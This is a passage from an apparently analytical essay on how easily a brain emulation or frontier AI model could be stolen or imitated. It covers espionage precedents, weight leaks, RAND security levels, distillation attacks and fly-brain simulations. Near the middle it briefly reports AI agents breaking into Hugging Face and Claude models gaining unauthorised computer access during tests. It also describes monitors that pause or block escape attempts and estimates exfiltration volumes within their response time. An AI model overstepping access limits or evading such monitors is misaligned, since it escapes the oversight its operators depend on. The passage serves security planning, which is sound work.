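The last row is the fairest comparison because the F-22 and the J-20 are both supersonic fighters, while the F-117 was a slow ground-attack aircraft. The longer periods also include many years when no rival could compete, because the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and China didn't yet have the industry or the money. A 40-year lead therefore partly reflects the weakness of America's rivals.

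Some of the theory had never been secret. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a method for calculating how radio waves scatter from the edges of an object. The US Air Force had it translated in 1971, and engineers at the aircraft company Lockheed used it to design a shape that radar could hardly detect. Soviet aircraft designers had made little use of the published research, like the Soviet nuclear physicists who overlooked the neptunium article.

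After the F-117 was shot down in 1999, local people carried off pieces of it, and a museum in Belgrade still displays some. A former head of Croatia's armed forces said in 2011 that Chinese agents had bought fragments from farmers, but nobody has proved it. Even if they did, they got broken parts of a 1970s design, whereas the Soviets who copied the B-29 had whole aircraft. China also wasn't trying to build an F-117, so the 18 years before it had the J-20 are weak evidence of how long copying one would take.

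Chinese hackers have probably stolen a large amount of American military data. *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (The Aviationist, 2023) quotes an account of intrusions in 2007, 2009 and 2011. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who had lived in Canada, pleaded guilty in an American court to helping hackers steal data on a transport aircraft and fighters. According to American intelligence documents that Edward Snowden leaked, the total taken from military networks was around 50 terabytes, as much as the roadmap's level 3 emulation would take up.

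It's hard to know how much this helped. The first J-20 flew in January 2011, so its designers must have settled the basic shape before the last of those intrusions. They could still have used stolen data for its electronics or coatings, or to plan how to fight the F-22.

### Why a stolen design might not be enough

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) makes the best-known argument that espionage has become less useful. Gilli and Gilli think the most advanced weapons have become exponentially more complex, so countries that start late no longer have an "advantage of backwardness" in building them. Many scholars of international relations had assumed that latecomers had this advantage because they could use the leaders' research without paying for it. Globalisation and the internet make information easier to get, but Gilli and Gilli think the extra complexity cancels out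 the benefit.

Andrea and Mauro Gilli compare two rivalries a century apart. Britain put HMS *Dreadnought*, a much more powerful kind of battleship, into service in December 1906, and Imperial Germany had a comparable ship less than three years later. China, however, was still struggling to match American fighters when they wrote. They say in an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, that imitation should have been easy for China.

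A stealth fighter's components affect one another in ways that designers can't fully predict. A larger engine intake may reflect more radar energy, and a more powerful radar needs more cooling. Engineers find many of these problems only by building and testing the aircraft, and a blueprint shows the design they chose but not the failures that came before it. A thief also has to manufacture every part to a high enough standard. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), the Gillis give the example of an engine with a 0.1 per cent probability of failure, which would be unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

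Engines are their strongest evidence. China had ready access to the Russian AL-31 engine and still had trouble with its own WS-10, according to The National Interest's *The One Enormous Problem Tailing the Chinese Air Force*. INSS's *Buy, Build, or Steal*, an American study written when the J-20 was still a prototype, notes that China's two best fighters used imported Russian engines, although one of them, the J-11B, was largely reverse-engineered. A jet engine's performance depends on how its makers cast and coat the metal, which nobody can learn just by measuring the parts. The Soviet copy of the Nene shows that a capable country can eventually work it out, but modern engines run much hotter and leave less room for error.

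The article prompted a published debate about imitation by rising powers (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019, in *Correspondence*). China has since built hundreds of stealth fighters, which provide a better test of the argument than was available at the time.

Janes' *Special Report* (2024) estimated that China had about 195 J-20s in June 2024, after adding more than 70 in 11 months. Balestrieri reports that open-source trackers now put the number at roughly 500. If both estimates are right, China has been adding about ten a month. The United States built only 187 F-22s, although it and its allies also have well over a thousand newer F-35s. China has also launched a second type of stealth fighter, the J-35, from an aircraft carrier, which only the United States had done before.

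These numbers make it hard to argue that imitation no longer saves time. The American prototype of the F-22 flew in 1990 and the fighter entered service 15 years later, while China's J-20 took about six years from first flight to service. The comparison somewhat overstates China's advantage, because the United States slowed its programme after the Cold War and the early J-20s used Russian engines. It also does not prove that stolen data saved the time, since China could see from the F-22 that such a fighter was possible and roughly what it should look like.

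On engines, Gilli and Gilli still look largely right. China did not publicly show a J-20 with Chinese engines until 2021, according to Li (2026), in *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A, J-20S*. The J-20's designers intended it to have a more powerful engine, the WS-15, so that it could fly faster than sound for long periods without burning extra fuel in its exhaust. A prototype reportedly flew with two WS-15s in 2023. But Newdick (2026), in *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, reports that the latest J-20s at a rehearsal on 4 December 2026 still had engines of the older WS-10 family. Newdick says the WS-15 may have problems, or China may now consider the improved WS-10 good enough.

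Outsiders can't measure how well the J-20 evades radar, so it may still be inferior to the F-22. But a rival can end a monopoly without an equally good product. Judging by the J-20, complexity delayed a rich and determined rival by about a decade, and the engine took rather longer.

### China's attempt to copy ASML's machines

The factories that make chips for a cluster large enough to run an emulation increasingly depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. An EUV machine prints circuits onto silicon with very short-wavelength light. It produces the light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, and focuses it with mirrors that take months to make. ASML, which makes the machines, had a working prototype in 2001, but its customers didn't sell chips made with EUV until 2019. ASML has never sold one to China because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has blocked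 exports.

Stealing a whole ASML chipmaking machine seems nearly impossible. In June 2026 American officials told ASML that they believed one might be operating in China, but gave no public evidence. ASML replied that a machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing (Gore-Langton, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, 2026). The company knew of 314 machines in use and 26 retired, none of them in China (TechSpot, *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*, 2026). An emulation project could keep a similar register of its scanners, but it could not count the copies of a stolen file.

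China is therefore trying to build its own. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a secret laboratory in Shenzhen that completed a prototype in early 2025. The laboratory relied on former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names. People who knew the project said it would have been nearly impossible without them. China had offered experts signing bonuses of at least $420,000. The team bought used parts through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates took components apart and put them back together while cameras recorded each desk.

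The prototype fills almost an entire factory floor and produces EUV light, but as of December 2025 it had not made a working chip. Its worst problem was the optics, which ASML buys from the German company Zeiss. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

News from 2026 is mixed. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that a state-owned company in Shanghai has begun making an older type of lithography machine. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML makes about 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). In October the start-up Langdao Silex unveiled an EUV light source and said that 90 per cent of its components came from China. The light source produces 15 watts,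 according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026), while chip factories need around 250 or more. Langdao Silex expects to have a commercial version in three to five years.

Forecasts for a complete machine differ widely, partly because the forecasters mean different things. The Chinese government's target is for a first working chip, while Christophe Fouquet, the head of ASML, said in a November 2026 interview that China was 10 to 15 years behind in the most advanced manufacturing (summarised in 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远*, 2026). The forecasters also have their own interests. Langdao Silex needs investors. ASML wants to keep selling its older machines to China, so it benefits if governments think China is far behind. The experts cited in Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) have less at stake, and they doubt that China can develop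 a viable machine within a decade.

If China were making chips in quantity with its own EUV machines by 2030, ASML's monopoly would have lasted 11 years, counting from 2019. If China needs 10 to 15 years from now, the monopoly would last 17 to 22. The longer estimate looks more plausible, given how long ASML took to get from a prototype to a product, but China knows the technology works and has hired people who have built it.

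An EUV machine has about as many parts as a B-29 bomber, but it is much harder to copy because its parts must be far more precise. Shilov (2026), in *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*, puts an EUV machine at 100,000 components, and Tupolev's engineers measured about 105,000 in the B-29. Tupolev could use metal sheets of the wrong thickness and still have an aircraft that flew, whereas an EUV mirror with errors many thousands of times smaller would be useless. Gilli and Gilli's argument is therefore strongest for machines in which small errors anywhere ruin the result.

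### Which of these barriers would protect an emulation

A rival that wanted to scan its own volunteers would have much the same trouble as China's engine and chip-machine builders. It would probably gain more from the owner's former employees than from drawings of the owner's equipment. A delay of ten years or more at this stage is quite possible, particularly if the owner's government restricts exports of the microscopes.

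A runnable emulation would be far more complicated than an EUV machine, but its complexity wouldn't slow a thief who only had to copy the file, and the owner would already have done the testing. Fifty terabytes of data about a fighter only describe it, so China had to build factories and test aircraft before it had anything that could fly. A stolen file of the same size could contain a compact emulation that was already able to work.

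The owner could make a stolen file harder to use by designing the emulation software for special chips that nobody else can buy. A thief would then have to rewrite the software for ordinary processors, where it might run slowly or the emulation might behave strangely. This would add some of the complexity that makes a fighter jet hard to copy. But the owner would depend on its own supply of the chips, and a thief who had taken the source code would know exactly what the rewritten version had to do.

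The chip-making barrier mostly affects how many emulations each side could run. A government that can't make advanced chips might still buy, rent or smuggle enough to run a few copies. That would end the monopoly, but the owner could run thousands and keep its lead. The barrier helps only an owner with better access to chips than the thief, and a Chinese project robbed by an American agency might not have better access.

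## AI models that were leaked, stolen or imitated

A trained AI model is the closest thing that exists to a runnable emulation. A developer trains the model on huge amounts of data to produce a file of weights, and anyone with that file and suitable computers can start using the model the same day. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). RAND lists only two things a thief needs besides the weights, which are computers and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), and a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

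### Leaked weights and leaked code

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted the files publicly online. The largest version had 65 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up 130 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. Within days a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to the public.

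The second leak was of a model from the French company Mistral. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a compressed version, with the weights rounded to save space, that scored close to GPT-4 on some tests. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it, and that it was an old model. RAND counts "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

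In both cases the developer had already given the files to outsiders, so the fact that LLaMA leaked within a week is poor evidence of how long a company could protect weights it keeps on its own machines. It is better evidence about an emulation project that has to share its files with partners, perhaps because it doesn't have enough computers.

In 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 source code files, with over 500,000 lines of code, for about three hours, according to Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*. The files were for Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's Claude models work on a user's computer, and didn't include the models' weights. Readers could study how the program directs the model, but they couldn't use the files to run Claude. A leak of emulation software would be more serious, because that software might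 be all that a rival with its own scanner lacked.

Three hours would also be long enough for somebody to download a large AI model. The 10-gigabit connection assumed earlier could transfer 13.5 terabytes in that time, which is many times the size of such a model but less than a seventh of a very compact, 100-terabyte emulation.

### The theft at Google

The best-documented theft from a leading AI developer was of confidential files from Google. Linwei Ding joined the company as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build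 an AI supercomputer by adapting Google's designs. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

The documents described Google's AI chips, its networking cards and the software that lets thousands of chips work together on one model. The charges didn't concern any model's weights.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government or known that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He let the theft convictions stand but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal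 After IP Theft Trial*. Ding was sentenced to a day short of a year in prison and ordered to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

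Nobody has shown that a rival gained anything from the documents. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury he never used them, passed them on or tried to sell them. The Wire China notes that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded them to anybody. The case is more useful as evidence about insiders. Ding was a feeble and disorganised thief, yet he copied files for about a year and still worked at Google many months later. Someone who needed to copy only one runnable emulation might have to go unnoticed for only a day or two.

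A thief may not need files to steal know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some methods for improving AI systems can reach a rival through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A rule for estimating a synapse's strength from its appearance might be short enough for an emulation engineer to remember.

### Has anyone stolen a leading model?

As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a theft of the weights of a leading closed model, meaning one whose developer keeps the weights private. This is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft can go unnoticed, and a government that had stolen the weights would have good reason to keep quiet. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) also identifies gaps in the rules that require companies to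 report incidents.

The record is also short. If four companies had weights worth stealing in each year from 2023 to 2026, it would cover 16 company-years. Even with no thefts in that time, the annual risk per company could still be as high as 17 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

Ordinary criminals seem to find it easier to steal access to a model than the model itself. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions at a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. The intruders took billing information, access credentials, datasets and other AI-related data, but the article doesn't mention weights. Greig also reports on gangs that hijack companies' accounts with AI providers and resell the access, in some cases running up more than $100,000 of charges in a day.

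A hijacked account lets the thief use somebody else's computers as well as the model. A gang could steal an emulation's labour in the same way, which would cost the owner money. But the emulation would still run only on machines the owner controls, so the owner would keep the monopoly.

### What it would take to keep out a leading state

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND identified 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND then defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should usually stop.

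| Level | Attacker | People, time and budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional acting opportunistically | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state, in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

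RAND claims less for level 5 than for the other levels, saying only that the defences there "could plausibly" succeed. In 2024 it thought no AI company could reach that level without help from national security agencies. The necessary measures include keeping the weights on isolated computers, giving very few people access, and building hardware that can run the model without letting anyone read the weights. RAND also recommends physically limiting how much data can leave the building.

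A limit on outgoing data would protect an emulation better than it protects an AI model, because the emulation is much larger. If the owner sold the work of 1,000 emulations, each on a video call that used one megabit per second, the building would need an outgoing connection of one gigabit per second. A thief who could secretly use one per cent of that capacity would take about nine days to send a one-terabyte AI model and two and a half years to send a 100-terabyte emulation. If the emulations sent only text, at 100 bytes per second each, even a thief who used the whole connection would need more than thirty years to send one.

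An insider could get around that limit by carrying out a bag of hard drives, so the owner would also have to search people as they leave. This would be difficult at a project with thousands of scanning technicians, unless the runnable files were in a separate building.

### Where the laboratories stand

AI companies don't publish independent scores on RAND's scale. An older forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most laboratories at level 2 or 3 and suggested that reaching level 5 could take five years of research and development.

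They have spent more on security since then. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April, and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. In November the company's chief executive announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). But Anthropic says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it will have to "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness in several areas, including preventing model theft.

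Nobody seems to expect level 5 soon. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 controls meant to achieve it by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff, because those take years to arrange. Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes a national programme for the same purpose in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The proposal suggests that Nevo doesn't think companies will solve the problem alone.

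The leading companies are therefore probably around level 3, and better in places. If so, a major government that made stealing their weights a top priority could probably do it within a year or two. An emulation project could do better by designing its building for security from the start, but it would have to begin years before it had anything to steal.

### Attackers and defenders in 2026

Eckersley and Sandberg thought the danger from emulations would depend on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. AI helps both sides search for flaws, which attackers use to break in and defenders repair. In 2026 attackers seem to have gained more, at least against ordinary organisations.

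Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in attacks using AI tools since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

AI is finding software flaws faster than maintainers fix them. Amodei wrote in June that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so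 about 4 per cent had a recorded fix. Until the maintainers repair the rest, anyone with a comparable model might find them again.

AI agents have also broken into computer systems. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of their hacking skills. Arnold and Llerena report that some of the agents ran on a powerful unreleased OpenAI model. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers after a mistake in setting up a test gave them internet access.

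These agents didn't steal weights. But AI companies now give agents a lot of work on internal systems, so the companies have to guard the weights against their own agents as well as outsiders and employees. An emulation project that used AI agents as engineers would have the same problem.

The companies have responded with automatic monitoring. According to Fortune, OpenAI's new tools should alert its security staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity by a model, and pause it if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic's system blocks actions that look like an attempt to escape a test. Half an hour is too slow to stop the theft of an AI model, since a 10-gigabit-per-second line can carry 2.25 terabytes in that time, but that amount is only about 2 per cent of a 100-terabyte emulation.

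A single well-guarded site may be better placed than most organisations. Its engineers can install patches as soon as they are available, run very little software, and use the best AI to search that software for flaws before anyone else does. A hospital or a small company can do none of this. The 2026 record therefore suggests that an emulation kept on ordinary company networks would be vulnerable to theft, but it doesn't show whether a purpose-built site could hold out against a leading state.

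### How distillation works

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer writes or collects many questions and tasks, sends them to the teacher, and records its answers. The developer then removes the bad answers, for instance by running any code the teacher produced to see whether it works, and trains the student on the rest. After testing the student, the developer collects more examples in the areas where it is still weak.

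The training step makes the teacher's answers more probable. Let *x* be a question, *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and so on the successive tokens of the teacher's answer, and *q* the probability that the student gives to each token. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

−Σ log *q*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>t−1</sub>).

The teacher's next token adds 4.6 to the total if the student gives it a probability of 1 in 100, but only 0.7 if the student gives it a probability of one half. A developer who owns the teacher can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to every other possible token, which carry much more information than the text alone.

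Distillation can be very cheap. In March 2023 Stanford researchers made Alpaca by training the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, for under $600. But in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found that models trained this way picked up ChatGPT's style much better than its knowledge. They improved little on tasks that the examples didn't cover. Developers now collect far more examples and choose them more carefully, so this result may understate what distillation can do today.

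### The accusations against Chinese developers

In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek replied in September, in material published with its *Nature* paper, that it hadn't deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages in its training data included AI-written text.

A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made the most detailed accusation, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This broke Anthropic's terms of service, and the company doesn't offer Claude in China. Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate and common way for AI companies to make smaller versions of their own models. The figures are Anthropic's own, and it competes with all three companies.

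AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about one per cent of the total.

Even the total of 16 million exchanges is small compared with the data a developer needs to train a model from scratch. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, they contain 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model, released in 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 400 times as many. Distillation on this scale could add valuable skills to a model, such as writing code or using software tools, but the developer must already have built a capable model on its own.

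### How far behind the copiers are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a rough idea of how long an AI company keeps an advantage. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are still only some months behind. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) was too bold in predicting that China would probably match American models within the year. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (December 2026), Lifland still judged that the American lead was far short of many years.

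The measured lag is shorter than the real one because it starts when a company releases a model, which the company may have already used internally for months. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't query, so a company that kept its best model to itself would be safe from imitation, though not from independent research.

It's hard to tell how much of the catching up is imitation. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and hid most of that reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a comparable model, and explained how it had trained it. DeepSeek could hardly have copied the reasoning directly, because OpenAI had hidden it, and other researchers got similar results using DeepSeek's published method. So DeepSeek probably did most of the work itself, though it was helped by knowing that it could be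 done, as the Soviet physicists were when they rediscovered the reactor lattice.

A few months is much less than the 49 months of the American nuclear monopoly, and less than the year that Hanson guessed for emulations. But AI companies have found it unusually easy to catch up, because they share published research, hire each other's staff and train on much of the same public text. An emulation project's rivals would be that close behind only if they already had scanners and had been working on neuron models for years.

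### Copiers still need computers

A large AI model of about one terabyte fits in the memory of 13 Nvidia H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each. Many companies and universities own that many. Based on Zanichelli and colleagues' comparison with Colossus, a moderately detailed emulation running in real time might need about 100,000. Renting those at an assumed $2 per chip per hour would cost $200,000 an hour, or about $1.75 billion a year. A lack of computing power would therefore stop far more thieves from using an emulation than from using an AI model.

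Differences in computing capacity matter even between the two countries with the most advanced AI. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A stolen emulation that needed the original Colossus's full capacity to think at human speed could do so at the Chinese site only if Colossus 2 were at least 14 times as powerful as the original. If Colossus 2 were seven times as powerful, the emulation would think at about half human speed.

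The gap in chip production is even larger. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of that memory grows from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold over the same period. Multiplying the two gives an overall advantage of roughly 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028, so the overall gap shrinks by only about half despite Huawei's progress on memory.

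China has other ways to get computing power. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that buying three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips abroad, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that American rules don't limit how many a customer may rent. But a government would hesitate to put a stolen emulation on a foreign company's computers, where the victim might find it.

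A thief with few computers could still gain from stealing an emulation. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia couldn't make money by selling access to a stolen model, because OpenAI has far more chips and can charge less. The same would be true of selling an emulation's labour. But a government that wanted a single weapons designer or codebreaker wouldn't need customers, and might think that one slow copy was worth $1.75 billion a year.

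### What a rival could learn from an emulation's answers

Distillation gives a student model some of the teacher model's abilities but doesn't recover the teacher's weights. Not having the weights hardly matters to an AI company, because customers pay for the abilities.

A rival would have very little chance of recovering an emulated person's brain state from what the person says. A person speaks about 16,000 words a day, which is 20 kilobytes at a generous 10 bits per word. The smaller estimate for a level 4 emulation, with 100 trillion synapses, is 800 terabytes, so a rival who recorded every word would need about 110 million years to collect that much data. Many details in the emulation probably don't affect behaviour, so a rival wouldn't need all of them, but nobody knows which ones matter or how to infer the strengths of someone's synapses from what they say. Recording more copies of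 the same person would provide more data, but much of it would be repetitive.

The useful skills would be easier to imitate, because the rival's AI model would already be trained in the language and most of what is in the professional literature. It would need training only in what this particular worker does better. If an owner rented out 10,000 copies of one excellent engineer, they would produce 10,000 years of recorded work every year. A customer who kept those records could use them to train a model for the same tasks. The imitation might fail on unfamiliar problems, as Alpaca's successors did, but it could still take over much of the routine work.

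This would reduce the owner's income without ending the monopoly. An owner therefore can't fully protect itself by keeping the files on its own computers and selling only the emulations' work. The owner could forbid customers to train on that work and limit how much each may buy, but Anthropic had rules against such use and still counted 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

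## Brain maps and simulation code that are already public

Brain researchers publish most of what they make, whereas AI companies guard the weights of their best models. Anyone can download a wiring map of a fruit fly's brain, a program that simulates the brain, and a simulated body for it to control. The owner of the first human emulation could keep secret only what it had added to what others had published. That might still be a lot, because nobody has mapped a whole mammal brain or knows how to predict a human neuron's behaviour from a scan.

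### The fruit fly map and its simulation

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes FlyWire, a map of one female fly's brain with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Davi Bock's laboratory had released the microscope images in 2018, and other groups supplied software predictions of where the synapses are and which signalling chemical each neuron uses. FlyWire's organisers opened the unfinished map to all fly researchers soon after starting in 2019. People from more than 50 laboratories helped correct it, alongside professional teams and volunteers from an online game. The corrections took about 33 person-years, compared with 50 for an earlier map of only part of a fly's brain.

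The brain has around 130 million synapses, so the map leaves out more than half of them, mostly because nobody could trace the thinnest branches back to their neurons. It still includes nearly all connections of ten or more synapses. The images don't show electrical synapses, through which current flows directly from one neuron to the next.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the map into a working model by giving every neuron the same simple rule. If *v* is a neuron's voltage and *g* the combined effect of the signals it has recently received, then

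τ<sub>m</sub> d*v*/d*t* = *V*<sub>rest</sub> − *v* + *g*  and  τ<sub>s</sub> d*g*/d*t* = −*g*.

The voltage drifts back to its resting value of −52 millivolts over about 20 milliseconds (τ<sub>m</sub>), and the incoming signal, *g*, fades over about 5 milliseconds (τ<sub>s</sub>). When a neighbour fires, *g* changes by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two neurons, upward if the neighbour is excitatory and downward if it is inhibitory. The neuron fires and resets when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts. Shiu and colleagues adjusted only the 0.275 figure themselves, to give a realistic response to sugar.

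Shiu and colleagues then stimulated the model's taste neurons and checked whether this activated a motor neuron that makes the fly extend its feeding tube. To test the results, they used light to switch the corresponding neurons on or off in living flies. The model predicted that one group of taste neurons, which researchers had thought attracted flies to salt, would suppress feeding, and in real flies it did. The model's response also depended on the wiring. When they shuffled the connection strengths, simulated sugar triggered the motor neuron in one run out of 100 instead of all of them.

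Of the model's 164 testable predictions, 91 per cent were correct. That figure makes the model look slightly better than it is, because 106 of the predictions were about whether activating a single type of cell would extend the feeding tube, and it usually didn't. Always guessing "no" on those would have been right 87 per cent of the time, compared with the model's 95. The model scored 84 per cent on the other predictions.

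The model leaves out learning, hunger, hormones, electrical synapses and the shapes of neurons, and every neuron in it is silent until another one stimulates it, so it is far from an emulation of a fly. But an employee could memorise two equations and a few constants. If the rules for human neurons turned out to be this short, no company could expect to keep them secret for long.

### Fly brains in simulated bodies

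In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and then ate. According to Carboncopies, a brain emulation foundation, the company's chief executive then appeared to confirm that it had uploaded a fruit fly.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The team combined Shiu and colleagues' model with published models of the fly's visual system and body, the latter called NeuroMechFly. It used the activity of a few neurons in the brain model to determine when the simulated fly would walk, turn or groom. Separate controllers, which developers had trained to imitate real flies, then moved the legs. The visual model had little effect on the simulated fly's behavior.

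*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* raises the question of how the brain could control a body without a model of the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Robin Hanson, another adviser, reposted the comment.

Researchers at the University of Washington responded with a parody, *The digital sphinx*, which connected a model of a worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body through a trainable network. The fly learned to walk, so a realistic walk is poor evidence that the brain model behind it is right. The paper's reviewers accepted this point but wanted the researchers to check whether a random network would have done just as well.

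Two later studies used maps that include the nerve cord. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran a network of 172,433 neurons in NeuroMechFly without training it. The simulated fly reached 95 per cent of the odour sources in its arenas, but only 18 per cent after they rewired the network at random. This looked like strong evidence that the navigation came from the real wiring.

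In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the experiment and found that a hand-written rule steered the fly. The rule slowed the legs on the side with the stronger smell, and the brain supplied only a single number for how attractive the smell was. Without the rule, the fly found no more food than a random walker. With the number held fixed, a scrambled brain navigated as well as an intact one. In Muñoz Arias's own tests, the wiring produced reflexes and feeding movements but not coordinated walking or stable flight.

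The rebuild is also evidence of how quickly a rival can make a rough copy of a method from its published description. Muñoz Arias, the paper's only author, posted it on 25 November, less than two months after Minnick and colleagues' paper appeared. But the description wasn't enough for an exact copy. Muñoz Arias had to guess at details that the original paper left out, and the rebuilt fly found only 71 per cent of the food.

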